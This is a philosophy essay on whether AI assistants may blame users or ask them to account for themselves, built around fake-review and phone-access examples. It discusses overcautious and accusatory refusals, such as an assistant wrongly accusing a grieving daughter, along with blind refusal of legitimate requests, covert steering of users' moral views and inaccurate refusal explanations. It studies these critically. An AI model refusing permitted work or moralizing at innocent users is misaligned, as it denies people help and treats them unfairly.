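If Ruth had posted fake reviews of her own, Martin could bring that up, and she would have to explain herself. He can also complain about an AI assistant. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) describes two ways blame might change an AI. A human supervisor could read the complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. In both cases the AI would behave differently, but it need not have accepted that it wronged anyone.

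*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) defends taking Strawson's objective attitude towards AI for three kinds of responsibility: having to give reasons for an act, having the act reflect on one's character, and being liable to blame for it. If this view is right, Martin would be right to treat the assistant as something to correct or switch off. It would also be strange for the assistant to hold him responsible when he could not hold it responsible.

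Current assistants give reasons when a user asks, and can withdraw a mistaken objection. They are less able to answer later for what they said. Magnus and colleagues note that many chatbots keep no record of a conversation after the user closes it, although some versions do. They argue that even if a chatbot performs better after apologizing, the apology didn't necessarily express a decision to reform.

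Equals have to be answerable to each other, since each claims an authority that the other also has. But an institution can answer for its officials. A motorist who objects to a parking ticket appeals to the council, and the ticket is still valid if the warden won't discuss it. So a company might be able to answer for an assistant that can't answer for itself, if users have some way to reach the company.

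### Respect that a chatbot cannot return

The most direct argument against treating a chatbot as someone who can hold you to account concerns what happens to the user who does so. In a paper that the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published in 2026, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, start from an idea of dignity close to Darwall's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

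1. To treat someone as a moral equal is to recognize their authority to make demands of you, and to expect them to recognize yours.
2. This kind of respect therefore works only between parties that can each recognize the other's authority.
3. Current chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that such recognition requires.
4. So when a person treats a chatbot as a moral equal, the respect misfires.
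5. People owe respect to their own dignity, and fail to show it when they give this standing to something that can't recognize them in return.
6. So a person who treats a chatbot as a moral equal offends their own dignity.

One of their examples is Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly planned to make a consul. A senator who deferred to the horse as a colleague would humiliate himself, however well the horse behaved. They also discuss people who complain to chatbots or ask them for advice. Complaining is a way of holding someone responsible, so a customer who reproaches a chatbot claims an authority that it can't acknowledge. Similarly, if Martin answers to the assistant for what he planned, he accepts a demand from something that doesn't understand that he could make demands of it.

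The claim that chatbots lack rational and moral capacities is more convincing about the moral ones. An assistant can follow Martin's defence, find the weak step and change its view when he is right. Someone who denies that it has any rational capacity must think that something is missing behind this behaviour. The paper's title suggests its authors would reply that the chatbot is mimicking people who reason.

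Recognizing Martin's authority requires accepting that he is entitled to something. If he types "write them" five times without adding a reason and the assistant gives in on the fifth, it has only yielded to pressure. If it held out against repetition but complied on hearing that the owner had agreed, it would at least be treating him as someone who can offer reasons. But a chess program also responds differently to good and bad moves without respecting its opponent. Such behaviour can count against the claim that chatbots lack the capacity to recognize authority, but it can't refute someone who thinks that recognition requires consciousness. And because the premise concerns *current* chatbots, the argument could fail for later ones even if its reasoning is valid.

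The step from misfiring respect to injured dignity is also open to question. Magnus and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Smith, who imagines apologizing to his dog for neglecting it. The dog can't take part in the exchange as another person would, but Smith thinks he could still find a good deal of meaning in the apology. Few people would say he had degraded himself. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that Smith, unlike the senator with the horse, doesn't treat the animal as having authority over him.

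Martin might write "You're right, she'd suffer for something she didn't do", and then take down a review he had already posted. He has recognized the owner's claims. He need not think he owed the assistant an answer, any more than someone who changes their behaviour after reading a novel thinks they owed the novel one. So their argument counts against apologizing to the assistant, but not against accepting the reason it gave.

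### What a simulated emotion gives a reason for

In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter argue that whether to do what an emotional expression calls for doesn't depend on whether the emotion is genuine. They regard the expression as an appeal to whoever perceives it. Shouting is an appeal to back off, and crying is an appeal for help. On their view, if an assistant's rebuke sounded hurt or angry, Martin couldn't ignore it just because the emotion wasn't real.

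A child who throws a tantrum because you won't serve candy for dinner is genuinely angry, but you still have no good reason to serve it. Conversely, if a robot frowns before attacking whoever is nearest, you have good reason to back away when it frowns, whether or not you think robots have emotions. Díaz and Blatter conclude that reasons to respond to an emotional expression come from features that normally accompany the emotion, and that an AI might have some of these features without having the emotion. They state that an appeal need not carry any entitlement or authority, so they are not arguing that an AI can make demands in Darwall's sense.

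They largely set aside bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, which at most help predict behaviour. If a robot needs to start a particular motor before it can move quickly, its angry face is no threat while the motor is off. A chatbot has no comparable body, so this feature gives Martin no reason.

*Action tendencies* are impulses to behave in ways typical of the emotion. Díaz and Blatter imagine an offended AI assistant that becomes less pleasant and gets your smart toaster to pester you until you make amends. You would have a self-interested reason to give in. If the café assistant sulked like this, Martin might drop the reviews to make it stop. But he would be responding to what Darwall calls goading, and he would have the same sort of reason to give in if a machine sulked over a misplaced comma.

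*Evaluations* are more promising. Anger normally involves judging that something is offensive, and an AI can assess an act even if it feels nothing. Díaz and Blatter describe a "morally-trained" Alexa voice assistant that expresses anger at a comment you made. If developers trained it on the moral judgments of people in general, or of the people such comments particularly affect, its anger could be good evidence that the comment was wrong. The expression would have to reliably match the evaluation, and the evaluation itself would have to be reliable. They also note that you would need to trust the designers. Someone who cares what their assistant thinks of them may have a personal reason to respond even if its judgment is poor.

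If Martin's request distressed the assistant, its *feelings* would give him a reason to stop, since it is generally good to relieve suffering. Díaz and Blatter think there may be no fact of the matter about whether AI is conscious, but that even a small chance that it is could justify some caution. However, this reason would concern the assistant's pain, which Martin could end by closing the window and asking a less sensitive program, and the owner would still lose her customers.

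That leaves what Díaz and Blatter call *motivational bases*, the desires or goals that make an emotion possible. A librarian who glares at you for talking wants silence, and you might keep quiet just because she wants it. She also has rules to enforce, which give you a reason to be quiet whatever she wants. Díaz and Blatter think that AI systems trained by reward can have motives in this functional sense. They knew of no AI with motives concerning basic needs such as survival or companionship, but they think that frustrating such motives could matter morally. An AI that wanted companionship might therefore give you a reason to stop insulting it. Its reason for objecting to fake reviews would be different, because the interests at stake are the owner's.

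Of these features, then, only an evaluation supports a rebuke on the owner's behalf, and it does so as evidence. Martin learns from a reliable machine that he may be about to do something wrong, much as he might learn from a smoke alarm that his kitchen is on fire. Van der Rijt and colleagues could accept this, because they deny that the machine has the standing of an equal, and a good source of information doesn't need that standing.

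### A rebuke that belongs to a role

In Confucian ethics, a good friend has a duty to tell you when you are going wrong. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, use this idea to argue that robots should sometimes rebuke the people they work with, even when this is impolite. They start from the robot's role, such as companion or teammate, and what that role requires towards a particular person. On their view, a robot that is a true teammate should care about its human teammates' moral development. They cite the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's principle that robots must help people improve themselves morally and refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

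Zhu and colleagues expect two main benefits from a rebuke. One is the virtue of reciprocity, *shu*, which means not doing to others what you wouldn't want them to do to you. Martin, for example, would presumably hate to have six invented customers complain about his own work. The other is what the philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, an innate tendency that can grow into righteousness. They count physical reactions, such as a red face and a racing heart, as part of how shame develops. Eventually, a person should learn to question their own conduct without a robot's prompting.

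Their account also covers when to speak. They cite Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian, for the view that a selfish desire will recede if blame comes as soon as the desire arises. In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, Confucius advises against censuring what is already past. A refused request fits this timing well, because the assistant learns of the plan before anyone has carried it out. Blame should also be likely to help the person reflect, so the robot needs some way to model what that person thinks and feels. For someone already given to reflection, a polite hint may work better.

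In his commentary, Gunkel welcomes the change of focus. He and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had argued that moral status depends on social relationships rather than inner properties such as consciousness. Critics complained that this approach gave little guidance about how to treat anyone, and Gunkel thinks Confucian ethics can supply some. He cares less about what the robot really is than about the part it comes to play in people's lives. But he objects when Zhu and colleagues say that robots might develop "moral knowledge" that transfers between contexts, since this seems to bring back the Western concern with general moral principles that their approach had avoided.

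The appeal to roles explains how a rebuke could be fitting without showing that the robot feels indignant, but it is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot. Friends may criticize each other, and they usually enter the friendship by mutual consent. A company assigns the assistant's role, and Martin may have opened the app expecting something closer to a typewriter. Zhu and colleagues accept that moral concern should be weaker towards strangers than towards close companions. By that standard, a care robot that has lived with someone for years has a better case for rebuking them than an assistant that met Martin two minutes ago.

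They also say their approach succeeds only if people recognize robots as agents, and cite research in which people do. That recognition may be enough for the rebuke to influence Martin, but it doesn't give the robot authority, because people can see agency where there is none. Van der Rijt and colleagues consider this tendency part of the problem and think companies appear to design chatbots to encourage it. The Confucian argument therefore works better as a case for a kind of moral education than as an account of what Martin owes a machine.

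### When the machine does the blaming

Altehenger and Menges argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems even if those systems can't deserve it, because blame does several useful things and some of them don't depend on how its target responds. If a self-driving car puts speed before the safety of pedestrians, people who condemn it can affirm that pedestrians matter and show others where they stand, even if the car doesn't understand what they say.

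Their argument can't simply be reversed to defend an AI that blames people. Protest and signalling work well in their examples because they mainly serve the blamer and the audience. When the AI is the blamer, these two functions are the most doubtful. A pedestrian who protests against the car stands up for herself and others on the road, but the assistant has no comparable injury of its own to protest against when Martin asks for fake reviews. It can say that the owner doesn't deserve them, but the chat is private, so neither she nor anyone else in the neighbourhood will hear it.

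Altehenger and Menges note that blame is an informative signal partly because people's reactions are quick and hard to fake. An assistant can produce a paragraph of stern prose with almost no effort. The paragraph may still help Martin predict that the assistant will refuse his next request, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone minds.

An AI is better able to hold a moral conversation about a person's conduct than about its own. Altehenger and Menges doubted that people could have a proper moral conversation with current AI systems about what those systems had done, because the systems couldn't explain or justify their decisions. When Martin is accused, he does the explaining. The assistant has to ask a sensible question, understand what he says about the vans and respond to it, which is much easier than accurately explaining its own workings. Neither the assistant nor Ruth could forgive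 him on the owner's behalf.

Blame can also change behaviour whether or not the blamer has a mind. People are harder to correct than the machines that Altehenger and Menges imagine, because a person may know what is right and fail to do it, or start blaming someone else. But those difficulties also arise when the blame comes from a friend.

Scanlon's idea of blame as a change in a relationship still applies in part to machines. Altehenger and Menges argue that an AI can take part in some relationships if it makes decisions and regularly meets the standards that govern them. An employer can stop relying on an AI that draws up bad staff rotas, as he might with a careless butler. An AI assistant could likewise check Martin's later requests more carefully. But if it kept no memory of him, the relationship would return to normal when he opened a new chat.

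Retribution changes most when an AI blames a person. Altehenger and Menges reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself, and doubt that blame can harm present AI systems at all. That doubt helps their case for blaming AI, because it removes the usual moral objection to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy. But a rebuke can hurt a person, so the objection returns when an assistant blames a user. If Martin were a teacher preparing a lesson on fake reviews, an accusation would be unfair to him. Even an AI with no needs or fears could wrong him with a false accusation, or at least its makers could.

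### Why a rebuke is less empty than an apology

Magnus and colleagues use Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology to show how much a chatbot's apology lacks. The features include accepting responsibility, recognizing the victim as a moral agent, conveying the apology to that person, feeling appropriate emotions and committing oneself to reform. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer had cost him 130 dollars, it replied that it understood his frustration and wanted to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

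They concede that many human apologies also fall short of the list's ideal. Their main argument is that an apology is a *performative*, an act a speaker performs by speaking, as when an umpire calls a play. If chatbots aren't the sort of agent that can do this, better wording can't turn what they say into an apology.

A demand is also something a speaker does, so the argument casts doubt on the last sentence of the assistant's challenge, where the assistant asks Martin to answer. It casts little doubt on the sentence before, "The owner would lose customers over meals that nobody ate," because that is a claim about the café that Martin can check for himself.

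Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot asserts things can be useful because it directs your attention to claims about the world. Similarly, when a friend tells you to look above Orion's belt, pretending there is a hunter in the sky helps you find real stars. But they think that pretending a chatbot is sorry usually directs your attention only to an imaginary chatbot with regrets.

A rebuke is more like the constellation than the apology. If Martin pretends someone has asked him what he would say to the owner, he has to think about her. He may discover that he has nothing to say to her, and that would still be true after he stopped pretending. But if the assistant wrote "I'm so disappointed in you", he would mostly be thinking about the assistant.

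Magnus and colleagues also allow that a chatbot's apologies could convey something real if it apologized more strongly for more serious mistakes and didn't apologize when it had made none. The same holds for rebukes, since users learn little about either act from an assistant that condemns a white lie and a forged prescription in the same tone.

### The assistant as a messenger

Perhaps the assistant doesn't need to address Martin itself, because it is passing on a message. The council can demand by letter that he move his car, even though a letter can't understand the demand. If an assistant is like the letter, its lack of authority and feeling doesn't matter. But it is hard to say whose message the assistant is passing on.

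One answer is that the message has no particular sender. The assistant conveys a moral reason as a textbook might, and Martin can accept or reject it. This answer requires the least of the machine, and fits what Díaz and Blatter say about an AI that relays other people's moral judgments. But a textbook doesn't demand that its reader account for himself. On this view, the assistant's final question invites Martin to think, but no one is waiting for his answer.

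The developer is a more plausible sender. The staff who chose the model's rules and training are people with the same moral authority as Ruth. Companies already speak through machines, as the bank does in its recorded apology. No employee knows about Martin's request, but a landowner who puts up a "No Trespassing" sign doesn't know who will come along either. However, the landowner approved the sign's fixed wording, while a language model writes a new message for each user and may accuse Martin of something that no one at the company would. It would be hard for the company to claim only the sensible rebukes as its own.

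Gunkel recalls that in 1985 the communication scholars Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert distinguished communicating *through* a computer from communicating *with* one. Email is an example of the first. Gunkel and others now study machines that are, in Andrea Guzman's words, "more than a channel or medium". An assistant that composes its own objection and replies to Martin's defence fits that description. It resembles an ambassador, who speaks with a government's authority but has to decide what to say in the room. So on the messenger view, authority and answerability can move to the company, but the assistant still has to understand the reason.

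The assistant might instead speak for the café owner. "What would you say to her about that?" brings her into the conversation, but she hasn't appointed the assistant to speak for her and doesn't know that there is anything to complain about. The assistant can tell Martin what she would probably say, as Ruth could, and he may find that harder to dismiss than a general remark about dishonesty. But it can't waive her claims, accept an apology or agree to a settlement over the vans.

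Martin's answer also has to reach a person. If he writes that the deliveries wake his children at five, the assistant can respond, but it can't forward a request to the owner for a different delivery time or tell him whether she would agree to one. The company may store the conversation without anyone reading it. Whoever delivers a demand should also carry back the reply, so a company that demands answers through its assistant owes users some way to reach a person when the accusation is wrong.

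His anger is just as hard to direct. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) doubts that people who get angry at machines are always really angry at the designers, and that anger at the machine itself must be irrational. But if Martin vents his resentment on the assistant, the people who decided how it should talk to him may never notice. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that humanizing AI makes it easier for its makers to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI can distract people from a guilty company, and that this is sometimes reason enough to blame only the company. They add that sometimes nobody else may be to blame, or it may be important to respond on the spot. An unfair rebuke from a commercial assistant seems to fit neither case, since there is a company to blame and Martin can email it later.

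An apology is the response most likely to go to the assistant when it should go to the victim. On Nick Smith's list, a full apology must reach the victim. If Martin had already posted one of the reviews, he could confess sincerely to the assistant and the café would still have its one-star rating.

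## Whether an assistant should ask users to answer for themselves

Suppose an assistant can give Martin a moral reason just as effectively as Ruth can. Ruth would still have to decide whether to speak. People often keep a true criticism to themselves because they are in no position to make it, or because they may have misunderstood the situation. The same reasons apply to an assistant. Its makers also have to consider that it talks to far more people than Ruth does, and that some of them are in a terrible state when they write.

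### Who may blame whom

Martin might respond to the assistant's challenge with "Who are you to judge?" In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure (2025) sets out the three conditions on standing to blame that philosophers discuss most. Under these, your blame is inappropriate if the wrong is none of your business. It is also inappropriate if you have a similar fault, or are complicit in the wrong, and haven't made adequate efforts to put that right.

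Martin made the reviews the assistant's business when he asked it to write them. A taxi driver shouldn't ask a passenger why her marriage is failing, but he may if she tells him to follow her husband's car. The company has a stake too, since its product would have written the reviews. An assistant has less reason to ask users to answer for a wrong they merely mention, such as an affair that comes up while they're asking for help with a birthday speech.

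A blamer's stake also affects what they can demand. If you insult a friend of Yaure's, he can't demand an apology for himself, but he can tell you that you owe her one. So if Martin has already posted a review, the assistant might tell him that he owes the owner an apology, though he doesn't owe the assistant one.

*Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing*, by Fritz and Miller, describes two leading explanations of why hypocrites lose the standing to blame. The first is that hypocrites are disposed to blame others but not themselves for the same fault, and so reject the moral equality of persons. An assistant that apologizes for everything hardly fits that description, and is closer to what philosophers call a *hypercrite*, who blames himself more severely than he blames others. The second is that hypocrites aren't committed enough to the norm they invoke. The assistant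 is more open to this charge, particularly if it wrote fake reviews for someone else yesterday.

The company that made the assistant may also be hypocritical. A student might want to pass off a novelist's paragraphs as his own. The assistant objects that he would be using her work without her consent, and he replies that the company trained the model on her novel without asking her. If he is right, should the assistant have kept quiet?

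Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, would probably say that an assistant should not ask users to answer for themselves. In his main example, Blake has shouted a casteist insult at someone and blames Amy for shouting a racist one. When she brings up his insult, he tells her to stop changing the subject. Upadhyaya thinks blaming Amy this way is better than staying silent, because she may still come to see what she did. He thinks it is still wrong, because Blake could have done better by discussing both insults with her. He compares Blake to someone who could carry both a baby and a parrot out of a burning building but saves only the parrot.

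By this standard, the assistant can criticize the student if it is also willing to discuss how the company trained it. A company that trained its assistant to avoid the subject would be acting like Blake. But Upadhyaya wants people with similar faults to work out together how each will make amends, and the assistant can't commit the company to paying the novelist.

An assistant can be complicit within a single conversation, for instance if it teaches Martin what makes a review convincing and then scolds him for wanting fake ones. The assistant's company may also be complicit more broadly, because it sells a tool that makes six invented customers almost as easy to produce as one. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of shifting blame to users from the company that introduced the risks.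 The best reply for the assistant's company is that refusing to write the reviews helps put right its own contribution. The strength of that reply depends on what else the company does to put things right, and Martin and the company are each still to blame for their own part.

What Yaure calls the standard account holds that a lack of standing counts against blame even when the criticism is fair. Yaure thinks standing matters only as a clue to whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. If he shouts from his porch that one of his married neighbours should have put the trash out, she can tell him it is none of his business, and part of her point is that he doesn't know how the couple divides the chores. In another example, a foreign student who has studied a political party closely blames its leader for treating a member unfairly. The student has no stake in the matter, but if the criticism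 is accurate and proportionate, Yaure doesn't find it obviously inappropriate.

If Yaure is right, a compromised company's assistant can still fairly criticize a user when it knows the facts. But an assistant usually knows little more than what the user has typed, so, like the man on the porch, it often doesn't know enough to criticize fairly.

### A mistaken accusation

Helen asks an assistant how to get into her father's phone without his passcode. He died on Tuesday, and she needs his friends' numbers so she can tell them about the funeral. The assistant replies, "I won't help with this. Reading someone's private messages behind their back is a betrayal. What would you say to him if he found out?"

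Suppose that 5 percent of such requests are malicious, and that a system flags 90 percent of the malicious ones and 10 percent of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it flags 45 of the 50 malicious ones and 95 of the 950 innocent ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged users, or about 32 percent, are malicious. The system classifies most requests correctly, but innocent requests are so much more common that most of its flags are wrong.

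Refusing all 140 may still be sensible. Helen can ask an aunt for the numbers, whereas a stalker who got into someone's phone could do serious damage. If we weigh only these harms, refusing everyone is better than helping everyone whenever helping a malicious user does more than about 2.1 times (95 divided by 45) as much harm as turning away an innocent one. Shops make a similar trade-off when they limit how many packets of painkillers a customer can buy. The limit mostly inconveniences people with headaches, who can accept it because it doesn't accuse them of anything.

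Blaming all 140 would mean making 95 false accusations. Weighing expected benefits against harms doesn't seem to be enough to justify blame, though a defender might argue that the benefit of reaching 45 wrongdoers outweighs the insult to everyone else. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, argues that if we understand our practices of holding people responsible correctly, belief has a role in them that a degree of confidence can't fill. Although a 32 percent chance of rain can be a good reason to carry an umbrella, a 32 percent chance that Helen is a stalker doesn't justify a proportionate amount of indignation toward her. To blame her, the assistant has to believe that she is doing something wrong, and these figures don't justify that belief.

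A better system would help, but for nine in ten flagged users to be malicious, its rate of false alarms would have to fall from 10 percent to about half a percent, with everything else unchanged. Even then, the figure would describe people who send requests like Helen's as a group, and she could fairly complain that the assistant had judged her by other people's intentions.

Martin's case is different because he said he had never eaten at the café and wanted six invented customers. He may have an innocent explanation, but the assistant is at least judging what he told it. The percentages matter most for requests that honest and dishonest people would phrase the same way.

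For those requests, the assistant could ask, "Whose phone is it, and do they know you're trying to get into it?" *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns people who direct AI agents, distinguishes being answerable for something from being blameworthy for it. Someone who is answerable can be asked for their reasons. They may have a justification, which shows they did nothing wrong, or an excuse, which admits a wrong but removes the blame. The question of blame remains open only if they have neither.

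Say the assistant asks all 140 flagged users about their purpose, and the invented figures below describe their answers.

| Group | Malicious | Innocent | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Flagged, then gave a plausible innocent purpose | 20 | 85 | 19% |
| Flagged, then gave no such purpose | 25 | 10 | 71% |

Suppose that helping one malicious user does three times as much harm as refusing one innocent user. Before asking users their purpose, the assistant does less harm by refusing all 140 than by helping them all. After asking, it does better to help the 105 who gave a plausible purpose and refuse the other 35. Helping the 20 liars among the 105 does 60 units of harm, but refusing the 85 innocent users would do 85. If helping a malicious user were five times as harmful as refusing an innocent one, the assistant should still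 refuse everyone, and there would be little point in asking.

The answers still don't justify blaming all 35 people who gave no plausible purpose, because ten of them didn't want to explain themselves to a chatbot. But if one of the 35 writes, "It's my girlfriend's and she'd go mad if she knew", the assistant can object to what that person has said. Asking also burdens Helen, who has to tell a program that her father is dead, though she would probably prefer that to being accused.

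### One company's morals in a great many conversations

When Ruth tells her friends what she thinks of fake reviews, some of them have other friends who disagree with her. But a company that trained its assistant to seek moral agreement would repeat one view to a vast number of people, often in private, where nobody else can object. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) similarly argues that people have always influenced one another's moral judgments, but the social consequences are worse when the same adviser is everywhere. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) adds the concern that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions.

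The worry would be less serious if users weighed the assistant's reasons for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In their first study, participants in the UK trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but it changed their answers just as much. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot that recommended the selfish option, and good reasons persuaded them no more than a restatement of the dilemma did. Answers moved about seven points towards selfishness when the chatbot gave no reasons, and about seven points the other way when its reasons were absurd. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

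The researchers conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. So if Martin tells the assistant "You're right", he may not have thought about the owner at all. But the participants were judging dilemmas the researchers chose, while Martin is defending his own plan, so he has more reason to look for a flaw in the assistant's argument.

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* responds to such worries by citing two studies in which evidence and argument were crucial to models' persuasiveness, which he considers good news for human rationality. But one of those studies concerned a US election, and people may treat facts about candidates differently from advice about who gets the last slice of pizza. His conclusion is also hard to extend to moral rebukes because the experiment that varied moral reasons found that good ones added nothing.

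A stronger reply is that silence doesn't remove the company's influence. Dai and colleagues point out that refusals contain moral judgments, which reflect the values that developers program into a system or that the system learns. A company whose assistant refuses to write fake reviews has imposed its view on every user who wants them. Giving the reason at least shows users what that view is.

This reply works best when people with very different values can accept the reason. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to lie about a neighbour's soup. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a more troubling group of conversations, in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, gaming and careers. Some ran to over 200 exchanges. Users kept asking for the AI's approval and often adopted its judgments as their own standards. Protecting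 a café owner doesn't require this kind of influence over users.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that an AI moral assistant that appeals only to its user's own principles may become an echo chamber for the user's moral views. If Martin's principle is that people who wake him deserve what they get, appealing to it won't help the owner.

### Pressure on what users think and feel

Martin might drop the reviews and still despise the owner. The council can fine a motorist for parking on the pavement, but it can't require him to be sorry. Similarly, one might think a company can refuse to take part in Martin's plan but shouldn't try to change how he feels about his neighbour.

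Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. A friend who sends you five articles on pensions after you have chosen yours might be doing this. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but argues instead that the persuasion is wrong when it goes against the person's will.

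The charge of paternalism doesn't fit the café case well, because whether the owner keeps her customers isn't Martin's decision. It fits better if the assistant aims to improve his character, as Zhu and colleagues' robot teammate would. An assistant could avoid much of this difficulty by talking about the owner rather than Martin's character.

Its defenders can also say that giving Martin a reason doesn't force him to agree, since he can reject it. That is true as long as nothing else depends on his reply. If the assistant refused to help with the letter to the council until he admitted that the reviews were wrong, he would have a reason to admit it whatever he thought, like a child who has to apologize before leaving the table. An assistant that wants sincere acknowledgment therefore has to keep helping people who don't give it.

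### Users in distress

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* gives an example in which a user says that pills had left them out of control and asks whether what happened was their fault. The assistant replies, "Illegal behavior can never be justified." The user has raised a possible excuse, but the assistant answers whether the behavior was justified. The reply could also harm someone who is already ashamed.

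Li and colleagues found that models responded to requests about suicide and self-harm with more sympathy and fewer criticisms than to other kinds of request. Still, about 40 percent of refusals in this category described the request as wrong in some way. Clinical guidance advises a non-judgmental attitude, and Li and colleagues worry that censure could deepen the distress of people who already blame themselves. Their study examined only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how often that happens. But demanding moral acknowledgment from these users has no obvious benefit.

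People in distress can still wrong others. Suppose a man writes that he can't bear being alone and asks for help telling his former partner's employer lies about her. He is suffering, but he is also about to do something cruel. If the assistant only soothes him, it treats him as someone to manage, which is what Strawson called the objective attitude. A neutral reply can also seem to condone his plan.

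Trying to be kind can also weaken an objection. In another example from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, a user says that one stolen vase doesn't matter because stores are rich, and the assistant begins by agreeing that it "may not matter much". With the man at two in the morning, the assistant could be gentle about his loneliness without excusing the lies. It could ask whether he is safe, decline to write to the employer, and say briefly that she could lose the job because of the lies, but it doesn't need to ask him to account for himself that night.

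*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes a similar conflict in how models treat vulnerable users. Doing what these users ask may enable harm, but overriding them undermines their autonomy and trust. The paper criticizes existing approaches for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy and offering little guidance on the replies in between.

### What a silent refusal leaves out

Most of the objections so far favour saying less, but that can also be disrespectful. *The Ethics of Persuasion* argues that we have a moral obligation, though not an absolute one, not to give up on persuading people because we distrust their ability to engage sincerely with moral reasons. That distrust is also paternalistic. If a company's designers omit the point about the owner because they assume that people like Martin never listen, they underestimate him. The omission need not be insulting if they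 have another reason for it, such as the risk of accusing Helen.

A mistaken refusal is also harder to challenge when the assistant doesn't explain it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) concerns models that refuse to help people get round rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. For example, a tenant whose lease forbids overnight guests might ask how to keep her landlord from noticing that her sister is staying for ten days to recover from an operation. If the assistant writes only "I can't help with that", she can't tell whether it refused because she would be lying, because it suspected her of subletting the flat, or because of a single word in her request. If it writes that the landlord is entitled to know who lives there, she can reply that nobody is moving in and that the rule is unreasonable.

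In Li and colleagues' sample, 23 percent of refusals gave no substantive reason. Requiring one would let users contest more refusals, but dishonest users would also learn what to change in their next attempt. The reason may also be inaccurate, because a model trained to write plausible explanations can give one that has little to do with why it refused. And the tenant's reply is useless if nothing she says will change the assistant's mind.

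A user can contest a refusal without anybody admitting fault. The tenant needs the assistant's reason and a chance to answer it, and the assistant can give her both without asking her to account for herself. So this argument counts against refusing without a reason, but it does little to support asking users to answer for themselves over simply explaining the refusal.

*Adaptive Capitulation* warns that overly restrictive replies can lead people to disengage or find a way round them. Martin is less likely to turn to another chatbot if he has seen the owner's side, but a rebuke might anger him and send him to one. Whether asking for acknowledgment protects more café owners than it harms depends on how users respond. But someone who thinks Martin deserves an honest reason won't base their case entirely on the outcome.

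### Between silence and a demand

An assistant could offer *reasons on request*: "I won't write these. I can tell you why if you'd like." Anyone who thinks it is wrong to persuade people against their will should like this policy, because Martin decides whether to hear more. It also spares Helen an accusation and still lets her find out what went wrong. But the people who most need to think about the owner may be the least likely to ask, and if Martin doesn't ask, he learns no more than he would from a bare refusal.

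Under *a reason stated once*, the assistant would tell Martin, "I won't write these, because the owner would lose customers over meals that nobody ate. I can help you complain about the deliveries." It would then draft the letter without raising the subject again, but would answer if Martin did. Dai and colleagues report that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to ones without them. The policy limits nagging and still gives Martin a reason he can dispute. Its main weakness is that the reason can still be mistaken, so it suits requests like Martin's better than requests like Helen's.

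The wording of the reason matters too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that AI moral advisers should be "inspiration and not authority machines", because inspiring people to act morally motivates them better than merely telling them how to act. Mentioning the owner's empty tables gives Martin something to care about, whereas "This is unethical" mainly gives him the assistant's verdict.

The assistant could also criticize the act, not the person. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) includes a scale that rates how strongly an AI's emotional support affirms a client's own moral judgments. A plain label such as "unfair" scores 2 out of 4, an emphatic condemnation of the act scores 3, and a reply that extends the judgment to someone's character or takes sides against them scores 4. The scale is for a different purpose, but a designer could use it to limit the assistant's rebukes to plain labels, which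 score 2.

An assistant can also judge a person's character through kind words. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested talking to a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can imply that the user is abnormal, and may provoke the user as much as open criticism would.

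An assistant can make a refusal less personal by presenting it as a rule for everyone, such as "I don't write reviews by invented customers for anybody." *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than judgments about individuals because they discriminate less between people. That also makes general rules insensitive to good exceptions, such as the tenant with the sick sister. Criticizing only the act would not have fixed the reply to Helen, because "Reading someone's private messages is a betrayal" still accuses her, even though it mentions no character flaw.

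Helen needed the assistant to ask her a question before judging her. The answer has to be able to change what the assistant does, and the wording shouldn't assume guilt. "Whose phone is it?" meets both conditions, but "Why do you want to spy on him?" assumes guilt. Asking Martin whether he has eaten at the café would be pointless, since he has already said he hasn't. The assistant could give its reason once and offer to help with the delivery problem. If he then writes that the owner's vans wake him at five and that she has ignored two letters, he has explained himself without being asked to, and the assistant can respond to his explanation.

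## What developers instruct and what assistants say

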